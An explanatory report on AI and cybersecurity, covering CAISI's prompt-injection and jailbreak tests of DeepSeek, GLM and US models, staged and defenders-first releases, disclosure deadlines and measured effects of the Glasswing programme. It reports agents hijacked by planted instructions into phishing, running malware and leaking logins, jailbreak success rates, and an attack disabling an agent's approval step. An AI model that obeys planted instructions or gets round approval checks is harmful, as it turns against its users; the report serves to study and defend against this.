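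### Government tests of DeepSeek and its rivals

CAISI has tried to measure whether one company's models are generally easier to attack than another's, which individual incidents can't show. Its first such evaluation, in September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models (R1, its later version R1-0528, and V3.1) with four American ones (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4).

CAISI tests for hijacking by giving an agent an ordinary job in a simulated workplace and planting malicious instructions in the data it handles. In earlier work, CAISI used AgentDojo, a test kit from ETH Zurich that simulates an office workspace, a travel service, Slack and a bank. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were 12 times as likely as those built on US frontier models to follow the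 planted instructions. Hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details, all inside the simulation. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models.

Gaps that large are unlikely to be noise. But according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, CAISI ran the model weights itself, so its results don't cover any filters on DeepSeek's own service. The evaluation was also part of a government plan to promote American AI, and the commerce secretary declared in the announcement that American AI "dominates". That is a reason to want a second evaluation from outside the US government, though it doesn't make the measurements wrong.

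CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 but reported only on capability and cost. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) independently examined the model's safeguards and found them brittle under adversarial testing on subjects such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) is the closest official follow-up to the 2025 security tests, though it concerns a different Chinese company. It compares GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, with other models, including DeepSeek's V4. CAISI planted 31 publicly known attacks in emails, calendar events and documents, and used the best one for each model and situation. None of them hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI then had software search for attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 appeared to resist these for longer than the other open-weight models, but not as long as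 the closed US ones.

GLM-5.2 did less well at refusing misuse. It refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when CAISI added public jailbreaks. But it never refused in ten longer tasks that involved building exploits for known browser flaws, apparently because the requests did not sound malicious. CAISI and the UK's AISI found something similar when they jointly assessed Moonshot's Kimi K3, whose safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive hacking tasks.

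In its security and safeguard tests, CAISI left the US companies' filters on, as they are for the public, and added no filters to the open-weight models, because someone who downloads a model gets none. The tests realistically reflect what each kind of user receives, but they don't show how much of the gap between countries comes from the models' training and how much from the filters.

### Speed, openness or effort

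CAISI's comparison of GLM-5.2 with other Chinese models is more useful for separating the possible causes. All of them had open weights, and CAISI ran them all without extra filters, but GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking better. Openness can't explain that difference, though it does explain why downloaded models run without their developers' filters. The most likely explanation is that GLM-5.2's developer put more work into safeguards, which would fit AISI's finding that a model's resistance to jailbreaks depends on such work. However, developers don't publish what they spend on safeguards, and GLM-5.2 may owe some of its resistance to newer training methods that take little extra effort.

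The evidence on speed is weaker. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. Axios reported in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) that the company held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the model's safeguards. After the release, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that simple techniques got past those safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same attacks failed against Claude models with safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and chose the tests, so the comparison with Claude should be treated with some caution. But if the figures for GLM-5.3 are even roughly right, the two-week delay achieved little.

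Speed probably matters more for ordinary security work. Putting a password on a database takes minutes, so DeepSeek could have avoided its leak without a six-month delay if somebody had checked which of its servers were open. A rushed company is more likely to skip that check, although DeepSeek has not explained why its database was left open.

### What a staged rollout can catch

Configuration errors are the easiest flaws to catch in a limited release. A large crowd helps find rare jailbreaks, but one competent person with a scanner can find an open port, however many users the service has. The trial must use the same servers and settings as the public release. Otherwise the developer may secure the test system and then launch on a different one.

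A trial can also reveal permissions an agent doesn't need. The developer can record which permissions testers' agents use and remove the others before launch. If hardly any testers let an agent make payments, the company can release it without that ability and lose little.

OpenClaw's maintainers couldn't do this easily, since anyone could install the software from the start. One of them warned on Discord that it was too dangerous for people who didn't know how to use a command line. Version 2.0, released in August 2026, made installation easier but still left the sandbox off by default.

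No trial can prove that a product is safe from prompt injection. Testers can find particular hidden instructions that work, and the developer can train the model to resist them, but an attacker can word the next one differently. A small trial also gives real attackers little reason to try, so a trial without attacks is weak evidence that the product will be safe once it is popular. If an instruction planted on a page hijacks one in every 100 agents that read it, the attacker gets about five victims even if all 500 people in a trial send their agents there. After a public launch with five million users, the same page could produce up to 50,000 victims.

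Developers can still limit the harm by widening an agent's permissions in stages. An email agent might at first only read messages, then write drafts, and later send them if the user approves each one. Neither the agent nor anyone who steals its credentials must be able to bypass this approval. OpenClaw asked users to approve dangerous commands, but depthfirst's attack turned that requirement off.

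## Why defenders might be given a model first

Early users in a staged release can look for faults in the new model. If it is good at finding flaws in software, they can also use it to repair browsers, operating systems and servers before attackers get anything as good. One argument for giving defenders this head start is that they have more work to do than attackers.

### The attacker's short route and the defender's long one

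After finding a flaw, an attacker needs to write an exploit (code that takes advantage of it) and use it, while a defender needs to write a patch, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it. The defender can't safely skip the testing, because a faulty patch may stop the software from working. Installation is slow too. *The Oracle's Gambit* assumes a patch takes nine weeks to reach everyone, based on an industry average for fixing known flaws. Tim Willis of Google's Project Zero, a team that searches for zero-days, said in iTnews' *Google's Project Zero to make faster vulnerability announcements* that a flaw is fixed for users only when they install the update.

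A patch also helps attackers. They can compare the new version of a program with the old one, which programmers call diffing, and often work out the flaw from what changed. Anyone who has not yet updated is then in more danger than before the patch was released.

### Why the 90-day norm is under strain

Defenders have traditionally got their head start from secrecy. A researcher who finds a flaw tells the software's vendor privately and sets a date for publishing the details. From 2021, Project Zero gave vendors 90 days to release a patch and users another 30 days to install it. Project Zero's *90+30 policy* gives the example of a patch released on day 47, which meant publication on day 77. If the vendor had no patch by day 90, Project Zero usually published anyway. The deadline was seven days for flaws that attackers were already using. Some open-source developers work to much shorter limits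 than 90 days. *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Dahlman, 2026) mentions a maximum of 14 days for flaws reported to the Openwall security mailing lists.

A good disclosure deadline gives the vendor enough time to write a patch while still pressing the vendor to hurry. But according to *The Oracle's Gambit*, secrecy protects users only if attackers don't already know about the flaw, the vendor can patch it before somebody else finds it, and attackers need longer to reverse-engineer the patch than users need to install it. AI makes all three conditions less likely to hold.

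The Linux flaw Dirty Frag shows how quickly others can find the same problem. In spring 2026, the researcher Hyunwoo Kim agreed a five-day embargo with Linux distributors so that they could prepare patches together. According to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*, other people who had found the flaw independently broke the embargo within hours. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a programmer whose AI agents found an exploit from only a rough idea of the flaw, before the public patch was available.

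That makes an earlier decision by Project Zero look riskier. Willis (2025) announced that the team was starting a trial of naming the affected product within about a week of reporting a flaw. He told iTnews that this would not help attackers, because Project Zero would withhold the technical details. A product's name reveals much less than a rumour about the flaw itself, but attackers can now do more with either.

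The best evidence on reverse-engineering concerns Firefox, whose developer, Mozilla, publishes security fixes in the browser's source code before shipping them to users. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes an experiment by the research group Epoch AI on six Firefox versions released in September and October 2026. Epoch AI had Z.ai's GLM-5.3 study the upcoming fixes and attack the current version. The model succeeded against all six, each time building a web page that could steal a file from a visitor's computer. The fastest attempt took 12 hours and none took more than 48. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, though the whole Firefox project cost over $100,000.

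GLM-5.3's attacks on the newest versions relied on a separate, unpublished flaw as well as on what it learned from patches. Similar attacks on Google's Chrome failed, although the researchers spent about as much on them. The result shows that an attacker with a modest budget and a model anyone can download can sometimes exploit a flaw before the update reaches users, but it doesn't show that every patch quickly leads to an exploit.

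Project Zero dropped the extra 30 days in November 2026. It now publishes details 90 days after reporting a flaw, regardless of when the patch comes out, and will cut that to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028. In *Policy and Disclosure*, Silvanovich (2026) argues that attackers can work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately, so withholding details after a patch gives users a false sense of security. Project Zero is shortening the deadline in stages because vendors warned that an abrupt cut would expose flaws they could not yet fix in time.

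Three days later, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announced a similar cut, to 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for the rest, which applies to flaws the company reports from January 2027. Anthropic says different people are finding the same flaw more often. Unlike Project Zero, it will still wait 30 days after a patch before sharing full technical details. Going by the Firefox experiment, withholding those details may set an attacker back no more than two days and $1,000.

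An AI developer can try to help vendors find or fix flaws faster by giving defenders a better model before attackers get it. Shorter deadlines put pressure on vendors but don't give them this help.

### A game with a lab, a defender and an attacker

*The Oracle's Gambit* models this choice as a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a move and the others respond. The lab moves first by choosing a window of 0 to 48 weeks during which the defender has the new model and the attacker has only the previous one. A window of zero is an ordinary public release. The lab can also withhold the new model from both sides for the whole 48 weeks.

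The defender and attacker then compete in weekly rounds over one to three flaws. In each round, each side attempts one step on one flaw, such as writing a patch or an exploit, and its chance of success depends on the model it is using. An attacker with a working exploit can use it every week. The first use does one unit of damage to the defender if nobody has a patch. The damage falls as another 11% of users install the patch each week. The researchers find each side's best strategy by working backwards from the last week.

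The lab's score is the defender's result minus 0.05 for every week the lab keeps the model from the attacker. In effect, the researchers assume that a week's delay is one-twentieth as bad as a week in which an attacker freely exploits one flaw.

The average waits show why the capability gap matters more than the level of capability. A step with a probability p of success each week takes 1/p weeks on average. According to the game's estimates, an attacker using Mythos Preview has a 31% chance of finding a flaw in a given week and a 26% chance of turning a known flaw into an exploit. The attacker therefore needs about 3.2 + 3.8 = 7 weeks on average for both steps. The table gives the same sum for other models, leaving out the shortcut of learning about a flaw from a published patch.

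| Defender's model | Attacker's model | Average time until an exploit is ready | Average time until a patch ships |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 39 weeks | 35 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 weeks | 13 weeks |
| Mythos Preview | Mythos Preview | 7 weeks | 10 weeks |
| Mythos Preview | Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 weeks | 10 weeks |

When both sides move from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, the defender gets much faster but goes from four weeks ahead of the attacker to three weeks behind. Installation still takes nine weeks. If only the defender has Mythos Preview, the defender ships the patch before the attacker is ready.

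The full game shows the same pattern. When both sides move from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, the frequency of attacks rises from 0.27 to 0.34, but the defender's result barely changes, from −13.79 to −13.22. The researchers call this a Red Queen's race, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay in place. If the defender has Mythos Preview and the attacker has only Opus 4.6, the defender's result improves to −9.47. Withholding Mythos Preview from both sides would not create this gap, because the defender would also have only the older model.

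When there are two flaws to fix, the lab's best window for Mythos Preview is 24 weeks, which improves the defender's result by 3.48 with a delay penalty of 1.2. Keeping the attacker a generation behind for the whole period would improve the result by only about 0.3 more, so the second half of the period hardly justifies the added delay.

The researchers also varied the success rates at random, with 150 draws for each of four model upgrades. Releasing the model early to defenders was the lab's best choice in 80% to 95% of draws. The share was lowest for the small step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 and highest for the jump to Mythos Preview, which improved attackers' skills more than defenders'.

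### How far to trust the game

The success rates are GPT-5.1's estimates rather than measurements. The researchers gave the model a set of benchmark results and asked it to estimate the rates as five different experts, including a malware analyst and a compliance officer. They used the spread between the five answers as the uncertainty. But because one model produced all five answers, they probably share its mistakes, and the real uncertainty is likely to be wider than the random draws suggest.

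One of the panel's estimates already looks wrong. The panel gave Mythos Preview a 29% chance per week of turning a shipped patch into an exploit, which implies an average wait of over three weeks. Ament and colleagues used an open-weight model to get working exploits from published Firefox fixes within two days. This rate had little effect on the game's results, so correcting it might not change the lab's best choice, but the discrepancy is a reason to distrust the panel's other estimates, which are harder to check.

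The finding that early release helps defenders also follows partly from how the game is set up. Keeping the better model from the attacker can't hurt the defender, because an attacker who had the better model could always work as slowly as before. The random draws test whether the benefit exceeds the assumed harm from delay. The researchers had no public data on that harm, and if it is large enough, the best window is zero.

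The length of the window is even less certain. For Mythos Preview, the median was 12 weeks with one flaw, and the best choice was 24 weeks with two. Real vendors have hundreds of flaws and many engineers working at once. The researchers say the game identifies a strategy, not a precise duration.

Some simplifications have predictable effects. The defender can see how far the attacker has got, which makes it stronger than a real defender. The attacker cares only about doing damage and has no costs, so it is more active than a real attacker. A more serious problem is that the attacker can't get the new capability until the lab releases it. In reality, a rival may publish a similar model or someone may steal the weights before then.

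### The probability of a useful head start

Commey puts that possibility at the centre of a simple formula. Suppose selected defenders deploy protection at a rate m, and attackers obtain a substitute for the withheld model at a rate s. The rates are per year, so the average waits are 1/m and 1/s years. If the window lasts t years, the probability that defenders finish before attackers have a substitute and before the public release is:

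m/(m+s) × (1 − e^(−(m+s)t))

The fraction is the probability that the defenders would win if the window never closed. The part in brackets is the probability that at least one side finishes before the window closes. The two can be multiplied because Commey assumes constant rates, which makes the time when the first side finishes independent of which side it is.

In Commey's baseline, m is 2.5 and s is 0.95, so defenders take almost five months on average and attackers take just over a year. The fraction is 2.5/3.45, or 0.72. With a three-month window, the part in brackets is 0.58, so the probability of a useful head start is about 0.42. A one-year window raises the probability to 0.70, and no window can raise it above 0.72.

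Now suppose defenders need two years on average and attackers need three months, so that m is 0.5 and s is 4. Giving defenders the model to themselves for a year then has only a 0.11 probability of protecting them, even though a year would sound generous. An endless window is hardly better.

Commey chose these rates as illustrations, but recent comparisons of models give a rough idea of how fast substitutes arrive. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry estimated how far the best open-weight model lags at hacking. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that a Moonshot model with weights published in November matched Anthropic's June model on three simulated networks. It also found that AISI's earlier estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag had broadly held. In *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests*, Abdullahi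 (2026) reported that Anthropic's own tests put GLM-5.3, from August, close to Mythos Preview at writing exploits.

If attackers need six months on average, s is 2. The table adds two cases with that rate to Commey's.

| Defenders' average time | Attackers' average time | Three-month window | One-year window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.8 months | 12.6 months | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| 4.8 months | 6 months | 0.38 | 0.55 |
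| 2.4 months | 6 months | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| 24 months | 3 months | 0.08 | 0.11 |

If substitutes are six months away, a three-month window in which defenders work twice as fast (0.59) is better than a one-year window at the old speed (0.55). A developer that wants to protect people should therefore put at least as much effort into speeding up its partners' patching as into extending their exclusive access.

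The lag between models is only a rough guide to s, because it leaves out theft and the time an attacker needs to get a model running. The assumption of a constant rate is also doubtful, because a downloadable model becomes available to everyone on the same day. If that day comes five months into the window, keeping the original model private for another seven months won't stop attackers from using the new one. The game's 24-week window would end about when a substitute usually appears.

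### Who gets the model

The formula covers a single deployment of protection, so it doesn't show how much of the world's software is safer. If the chosen recipients maintain half of the software that attackers might target, and nobody else gets protection, a probability of 0.42 for their half averages to 0.21 for the whole. Attackers can also switch to the other half. Recipients who maintain widely used components do a disproportionate amount of good, because one patch can protect thousands of products.

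Any list of recipients will look like favouritism to those who aren't on it. A security company with early access can offer its customers something that its rivals can't. Commey points out that restricted access also protects the developer's subscription revenue and keeps customers dependent on the developer, whether or not defenders get a useful head start. *The Oracle's Gambit* assumes that a lab only loses by delaying release, which suggests that labs will choose early-access windows that are too short. But a lab that can charge its partners well during the window may prefer one that is too long.

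Commey proposes tying the early-access window to milestones, such as tested patches, protected systems and the number of open-source components covered. Outsiders could then tell a real head start from "privileged access that never became protection". The milestones would also give the developer a reason to choose recipients who can protect the most people, though they wouldn't make the choice fair. However, milestones don't slow down attackers. If a substitute model appears before the partners have finished, the developer needs to reconsider the window, because extending it may hold back the excluded defenders more than the attackers.

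Recipients may also leak the model. Commey's formula leaves out this risk, but it can be added as another way for attackers to get the capability. If a leak happened once every two years on average, s would rise from 2 to 2.5. With defenders at their original speed, the probability for a three-month window would fall only from 0.38 to 0.36. A moderate risk of leaks therefore makes a short window only slightly less effective. Hosting the model reduces the risk, though any leak of the weights would be permanent.

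The defenders' discoveries can leak even if the model doesn't. Every fix that a partner publishes shows attackers where to look, so the more flaws the partners fix, the more clues attackers get. Ament and colleagues recommend that software makers keep security fixes private until they are ready to ship them, and then ship them quickly. That is difficult for open-source projects, which usually work in public.

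Countries left out of a programme still get part of the benefit. A patch for a popular browser protects users everywhere, including those whose governments and companies never had access to the model. But software written for one country's hospitals or tax office doesn't benefit unless its maintainers have access. Adding more countries improves coverage but makes leaks more likely.

The cybersecurity expert Melissa Hathaway wants governments, vendors and infrastructure operators to coordinate repairs internationally, according to Schneier on Security's *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (2026). She also warns about old systems that vendors no longer support. Early access to a model does little to protect these systems, because even if someone finds the flaws, there may be nobody to write and ship the patches.

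Small maintainers may get more reports than they can handle. Anthropic offers important open-source projects free scans with its strongest models, and tries to include a patch or workaround with each flaw it reports under its disclosure policy. It also agrees on a pace with maintainers before sending them many findings. A volunteer still has to check that each patch works and breaks nothing else. In *The Oracle's Gambit*, the defender's result depended more on the speed of writing and testing patches than on the speed of finding flaws. If real projects are similar, paying for more testers may protect users better than running another scan.

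## Measured effects of Anthropic's defenders-first release

In 2026 Anthropic gave selected defenders a 63-day head start with Claude Mythos Preview before releasing a model of the same class to the public. The companies with early access then disclosed far more flaws in their own products. It is hard to tell how much of the increase came from the model, and whether it made anyone safer.

### From partners to the public

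Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos Preview with Cybersecurity Capabilities but Withholds Public Access*, the model had found and exploited zero-days in every major operating system and browser. Its oldest find was a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, a system known for its security. When Anthropic tested models on known Firefox flaws, Mythos Preview wrote a working exploit 181 times, while its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded twice in several hundred attempts.

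Anthropic gave access to the model only through a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists 12 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and Anthropic itself, and mentions over 40 other organisations that maintain critical software. These participants could use the model for defensive work on their own software and on open-source projects. Anthropic promised to cover up to $100 million of their usage and to donate $4 million to open-source security groups. Many of the partners had already been using the model for several weeks.

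On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. It estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect over 100 million people. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that the first partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, and that the bottleneck was now checking, disclosing and patching them.

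In the same announcement, Anthropic wrote that it had not yet built safeguards strong enough for a general release and that, to its knowledge, no other developer had either. Seven days later it released Claude Fable 5 to the public and described the safeguards as robust enough. Anthropic did not explain in either announcement what changed in that week.

### What each class of user gets

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards. When Fable 5's classifiers detect a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers it and the user is told. The same happens with apparent attempts at distillation, which means training a rival model on Fable 5's answers. The hacking classifiers cover exploits and other steps of an attack, such as scouting a network and moving between its machines. Anthropic said at launch that fewer than 5% of sessions triggered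 a handover to Opus 4.8.

| Version | Who can use it | Hacking requests | Biology and chemistry requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Anyone | Opus 4.8 answers | Opus 4.8 answers most of them |
| Mythos 5 for cyber defence | Glasswing members | Mythos 5 answers | Safeguards stay on |
| Biology programme, planned at launch | A few life-science researchers | Safeguards stay on | The full model answers |

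Anthropic picked the Glasswing members itself and consulted the US government about adding more. It also promised a programme that security organisations could apply to, but Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* reports that the programme had no clear timeline. In October Anthropic merged Glasswing with its Cyber Verification Program, which approves organisations for particular defensive tasks. The combined scheme has three levels of access, according to Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*.

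Because of these tiers, the defenders' head start in hacking didn't end when the public got Fable 5. Unless members of the public got past the classifiers, the best hacking help they could get from Anthropic was Opus 4.8's. For part of June they had neither new model, because Anthropic suspended both after a US government order. The head start arguably lasted until late August, about 20 weeks instead of the nine before Fable 5's release. That was when Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, which came close to Mythos Preview at writing exploits in Anthropic's own tests. Anthropic had predicted in June that many other companies would have such models within six to 12 months, but the first came close in less than three months.

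### OpenAI's restricted cyber models

OpenAI also offers vetted users a variant with fewer restrictions, which *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to 16 Countries* (Liyanage, 2026) calls GPT-5.5-Cyber. But OpenAI didn't withhold the underlying model, GPT-5.5, from the public for long. It put the model on general sale in April with limits on risky hacking requests. Axios reports that OpenAI reserves unrestricted access for vetted security researchers, government partners and corporate partners.

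OpenAI had less of a head start to give defenders. ExploitBench, a test that CAISI uses, measures how many of an attacker's goals a model achieves against flawed software. Mythos Preview scored 57.2, GPT-5.5 scored 40.7 and Opus 4.8 scored 38.1. But OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber reaches thousands of individuals, while Glasswing had about 200 organisations in June and no independent researchers. Leaving out independent researchers is a drawback because they find many of the flaws in commercial software.

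### How Mosk measured the effect

In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, Thomas Mosk of Queen Mary University of London used public records of software flaws to estimate what Glasswing changed. Disclosed flaws normally get a number in an international list called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). Mosk collected all 176,384 CVEs published between January 2024 and October 2026, plus 720 flaws that appeared only in China's national database. He studied 13 firms with early access: the 12 launch partners and IBM, which joined in May.

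AI tools were improving everywhere, so a before-and-after count would include changes that would have happened without Glasswing. Mosk compared the growth in partners' disclosures with the growth at firms that had no access, a method called difference-in-differences. If the partners' disclosures tripled while the other firms' rose by half, the estimated effect of Glasswing would be a doubling, because 3 ÷ 1.5 = 2. This estimate is correct only if disclosures would have grown at the same rate in both groups without Glasswing.

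The main comparison group is 267 Chinese firms, including Huawei, Lenovo and the router makers Tenda and TOTOLINK. Anthropic has barred Chinese-controlled companies from all its models since September 2025, so none of them could have joined Glasswing. They make products similar to the partners', such as phones, operating systems and network equipment. About 94% of their recent flaws have CVE numbers, so most appear in the same records as the partners' flaws.

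Mosk's second comparison group is 26 large firms from outside China, such as Oracle, Intel and Adobe. They are more like the partners, but some may have joined Glasswing on 2 June, and Anthropic didn't name the new members. Mosk therefore ended this comparison in May. That was sensible, as Oracle's monthly disclosures rose from about 28 flaws before the launch to over 700 from June to September.

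### More disclosures, with no slower fixes

Over the six months after the launch, the partners' disclosures of flaws rose by about 120% relative to those of the Chinese firms, or roughly 36 extra flaws per firm each month. Disclosures of high-impact flaws, which can do more damage than the median flaw, rose by about 150%. Disclosures of flaws that an attacker can exploit remotely without an account roughly doubled.

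The partners found harder bugs as well as easy ones. Flaws that require some understanding of what a program is meant to do, such as missing permission checks, rose about as much as memory errors, which AI is especially good at finding because a crash confirms that the error is real. The median time between reserving a CVE number and publishing the flaw fell from 75 days to 22. A backlog would have produced longer gaps, so the partners don't seem to have been clearing out old reports.

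To see whether these discoveries slowed repairs, Mosk looked at flaws reported through the Zero Day Initiative, which passes outside researchers' findings to vendors and records the dates. The partners fixed these flaws about as fast as before, or faster, and the data rule out a slowdown of more than roughly 13%. The median time for Linux distributions such as Debian and Ubuntu to ship a fix for a partner's published flaw stayed at one day.

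These figures leave out flaws that are not yet fixed. The estimated increase is about 470 extra disclosures a month across the 13 firms. At that rate, publishing the 10,000 serious flaws that partners found in the first weeks would take 21 months. The comparison is rough, since about 50 organisations found the 10,000, but it suggests a long queue of undisclosed flaws that Mosk's data can't capture.

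### How much of the increase came from Mythos

The size of the effect depends on the comparison. The percentages below come from converting Mosk's estimates, most of which he reports as logarithms.

| Comparison | Change in partners' disclosures |
|---|---|
| All 267 Chinese firms | +119% |
| Same, giving large firms more weight | +211% |
| Only the 27 Chinese technology firms that Mosk lists by name | About +90% |
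| All Chinese firms, with a separate effect from February, when Opus 4.6 came out | +63% |
| 26 large non-Chinese firms, to May only | +40% |
| Pretend launch in April 2025 | −3% |

The last row is reassuring because the method finds almost no effect in a year when nothing happened. Before the partners got the model, their disclosures also showed no clear sign of diverging from the Chinese firms'. But Anthropic chose the partners because their software is so important, and firms like these may have been ready to make better use of any new AI tool.

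Chinese firms also lacked Anthropic's ordinary models. Mosk tests for this by allowing for the partners to pull ahead from February, when Anthropic released Opus 4.6, and again from April. Mosk attributes a 63% increase to the period of access to Mythos Preview. That estimate may be too low, because many partners were already using Mythos Preview in March, which the test counts towards Opus 4.6.

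Timing partly explains the 40% figure, because the comparison covers only April and May and vendors need time to turn discoveries into patches. Microsoft went from about 100 flaws a month before the launch to 178 in those two months and 592 a month over the summer. Still, the estimate for the most similar firms is the smallest in the table (apart from the pretend launch) and only weakly significant by Mosk's standard test, so "more than doubled" is not a settled measure of the model's effect.

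Another reason for caution is that outsiders found many of the flaws. Published finds by the average partner's own staff rose from about 4 a month to 32, which is the best evidence that the model helped. But reports from outsiders rose more in absolute terms, from 18 a month to 54. Some of these outsiders may have worked for other Glasswing members, but reports from unaffiliated individuals, who presumably used public AI models, also tripled. Mosk's main estimate includes these individuals' work because they didn't turn to Chinese products to the same extent.

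China's disclosure rules could also distort the results. Vendors there must report flaws to a ministry within two days, and nobody may publish details before a fix is ready. These rules date from 2021, so they affect the comparison only if the authorities began enforcing them differently around April 2026. Mosk found no sign of that. Chinese vendors published more of their own flaws after the launch (62 a month, up from 46), and the share published through independent bodies barely changed. Public data would not show any flaws that the Chinese authorities kept out of every database.

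The study also counts disclosures, which are only a proxy for discoveries because companies can fix flaws without announcing them. Companies could have started announcing more or fewer of the flaws they fixed once people began watching what Glasswing's partners would find.

### Where outside researchers went

After April, outside researchers who sought bounties for flaws in the partners' software competed with company teams that had a much better tool. Mosk followed 7,237 researchers who were credited with at least one flaw in 2024. After the launch, those who had worked only on the partners' code reported 57% fewer flaws in it than researchers without that background, after adjusting for earlier differences between the two groups. They reported about two and a half times as many in the code of other non-Chinese vendors, and were no more likely to stop working.

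A researcher who had mostly studied the partners' code lost only about one credited flaw every two years. The decline may have started earlier, since these researchers' reports on that code were already falling gradually during 2025. Meanwhile, researchers with no credits in 2024 quadrupled their reports to the partners, so the partners as a whole did not run short of outside help.

If the researchers moved because of Glasswing, some of its benefit reached companies that had no access to the model. It isn't clear whether the researchers gained, because Mosk measured the flaws they were credited with and not what they earned.

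### Why the share of exploited flaws fell

The extra disclosures gave attackers more clues, but a smaller share of the partners' flaws came under attack. Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the partners' flaws within a month of publication. After the launch, that share fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to the Chinese firms. The chance that a flaw was a zero-day, meaning attackers were already using it when it became public, fell by about 70% relative to the Chinese firms and 60% relative to the large non-Chinese firms.

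However, the number of exploited flaws did not change, and this number matters more to the software's users than the share of flaws exploited. Both before and after the launch, the partners published about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months. The share fell from 1.9% to 1.0% because the partners, across all 13 firms, published more flaws in total: about 670 a month in April and May, up from about 340 a month before the launch.

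The zero-day share is especially prone to this effect. Scanning code mostly turns up flaws that nobody is attacking, while companies often learn about a zero-day by detecting an attack. Adding hundreds of flaws found by scanning therefore lowers the zero-day share, even if Mythos Preview finds none that attackers would otherwise have used.

If defenders are finding flaws before attackers do, the number of zero-days should eventually fall. It may be too early to see a fall, because when Glasswing began, attackers had probably already developed most of the zero-days they used last summer. The partners also have only about four zero-days a month, so even a large drop would be hard to detect. Mosk can rule out a doubling of attacks but not a moderate rise or fall, and calls the decline in the exploited share "suggestive rather than established". The comparison with Chinese products relies on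 only eight exploited flaws. Attacks on those products also come to light later, a median of 175 days after publication, so a one-month or three-month window misses most of them.

The more solid finding is that a large increase in published flaws didn't bring an obvious increase in attacks. A lack of tools doesn't explain this, because public exploit code for the partners' flaws grew about as fast as the disclosures did. In an interview with Open Source Security (2026), Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck described a similar pattern for software in general, with published flaws well up but the number exploited not growing. His account is only partly independent evidence, because Mosk used VulnCheck's list of exploited flaws along with the US government's.

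Mosk had no data on whether users installed the patches, and attacks on people who update slowly may come after the study's three-month limit.

### Firefox and the open-source backlog

A defenders-first window worked well for Firefox. *The Oracle's Gambit* reports that Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in the browser before the model's public release. Mozilla employs engineers who know the code and has a system for sending updates to users.

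Besides giving partners the model, Anthropic scans open-source software itself and keeps a public ledger of the results. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) found 37,966 entries in the ledger on 2 November, of which only 217 were marked fixed. Another 4,866 had been sent to maintainers, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). In the previous two months, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 entries but only 15 fixes.

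Dividing 217 fixes by 37,966 candidates gives a misleading fix rate of 0.6%. The candidates are all the distinct crashes and suspected flaws that Claude produced, counted before anyone checked them (Anthropic, *About this dashboard*, 2026). The count of 217 fixes is also too low. Anthropic knows of 629 flaws for which maintainers have released a fix, including some whose maintainers never replied to the report (Cornelißen, *Glasswing*, 2026).

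A fairer measure compares patches with the flaws Anthropic reported to maintainers. A mailing-list post at Openwall (2026) preserves the May figures, and Anthropic (2026) gives the November figures.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Open-source projects | 281 | 680 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knew | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
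| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Over those five months, maintainers patched about 100 flaws a month while Anthropic reported about 650. The share of reported flaws that had been patched doubled, but the backlog of unpatched flaws tripled. VulnCheck's basic complaint holds up even on the figures most favorable to Anthropic.

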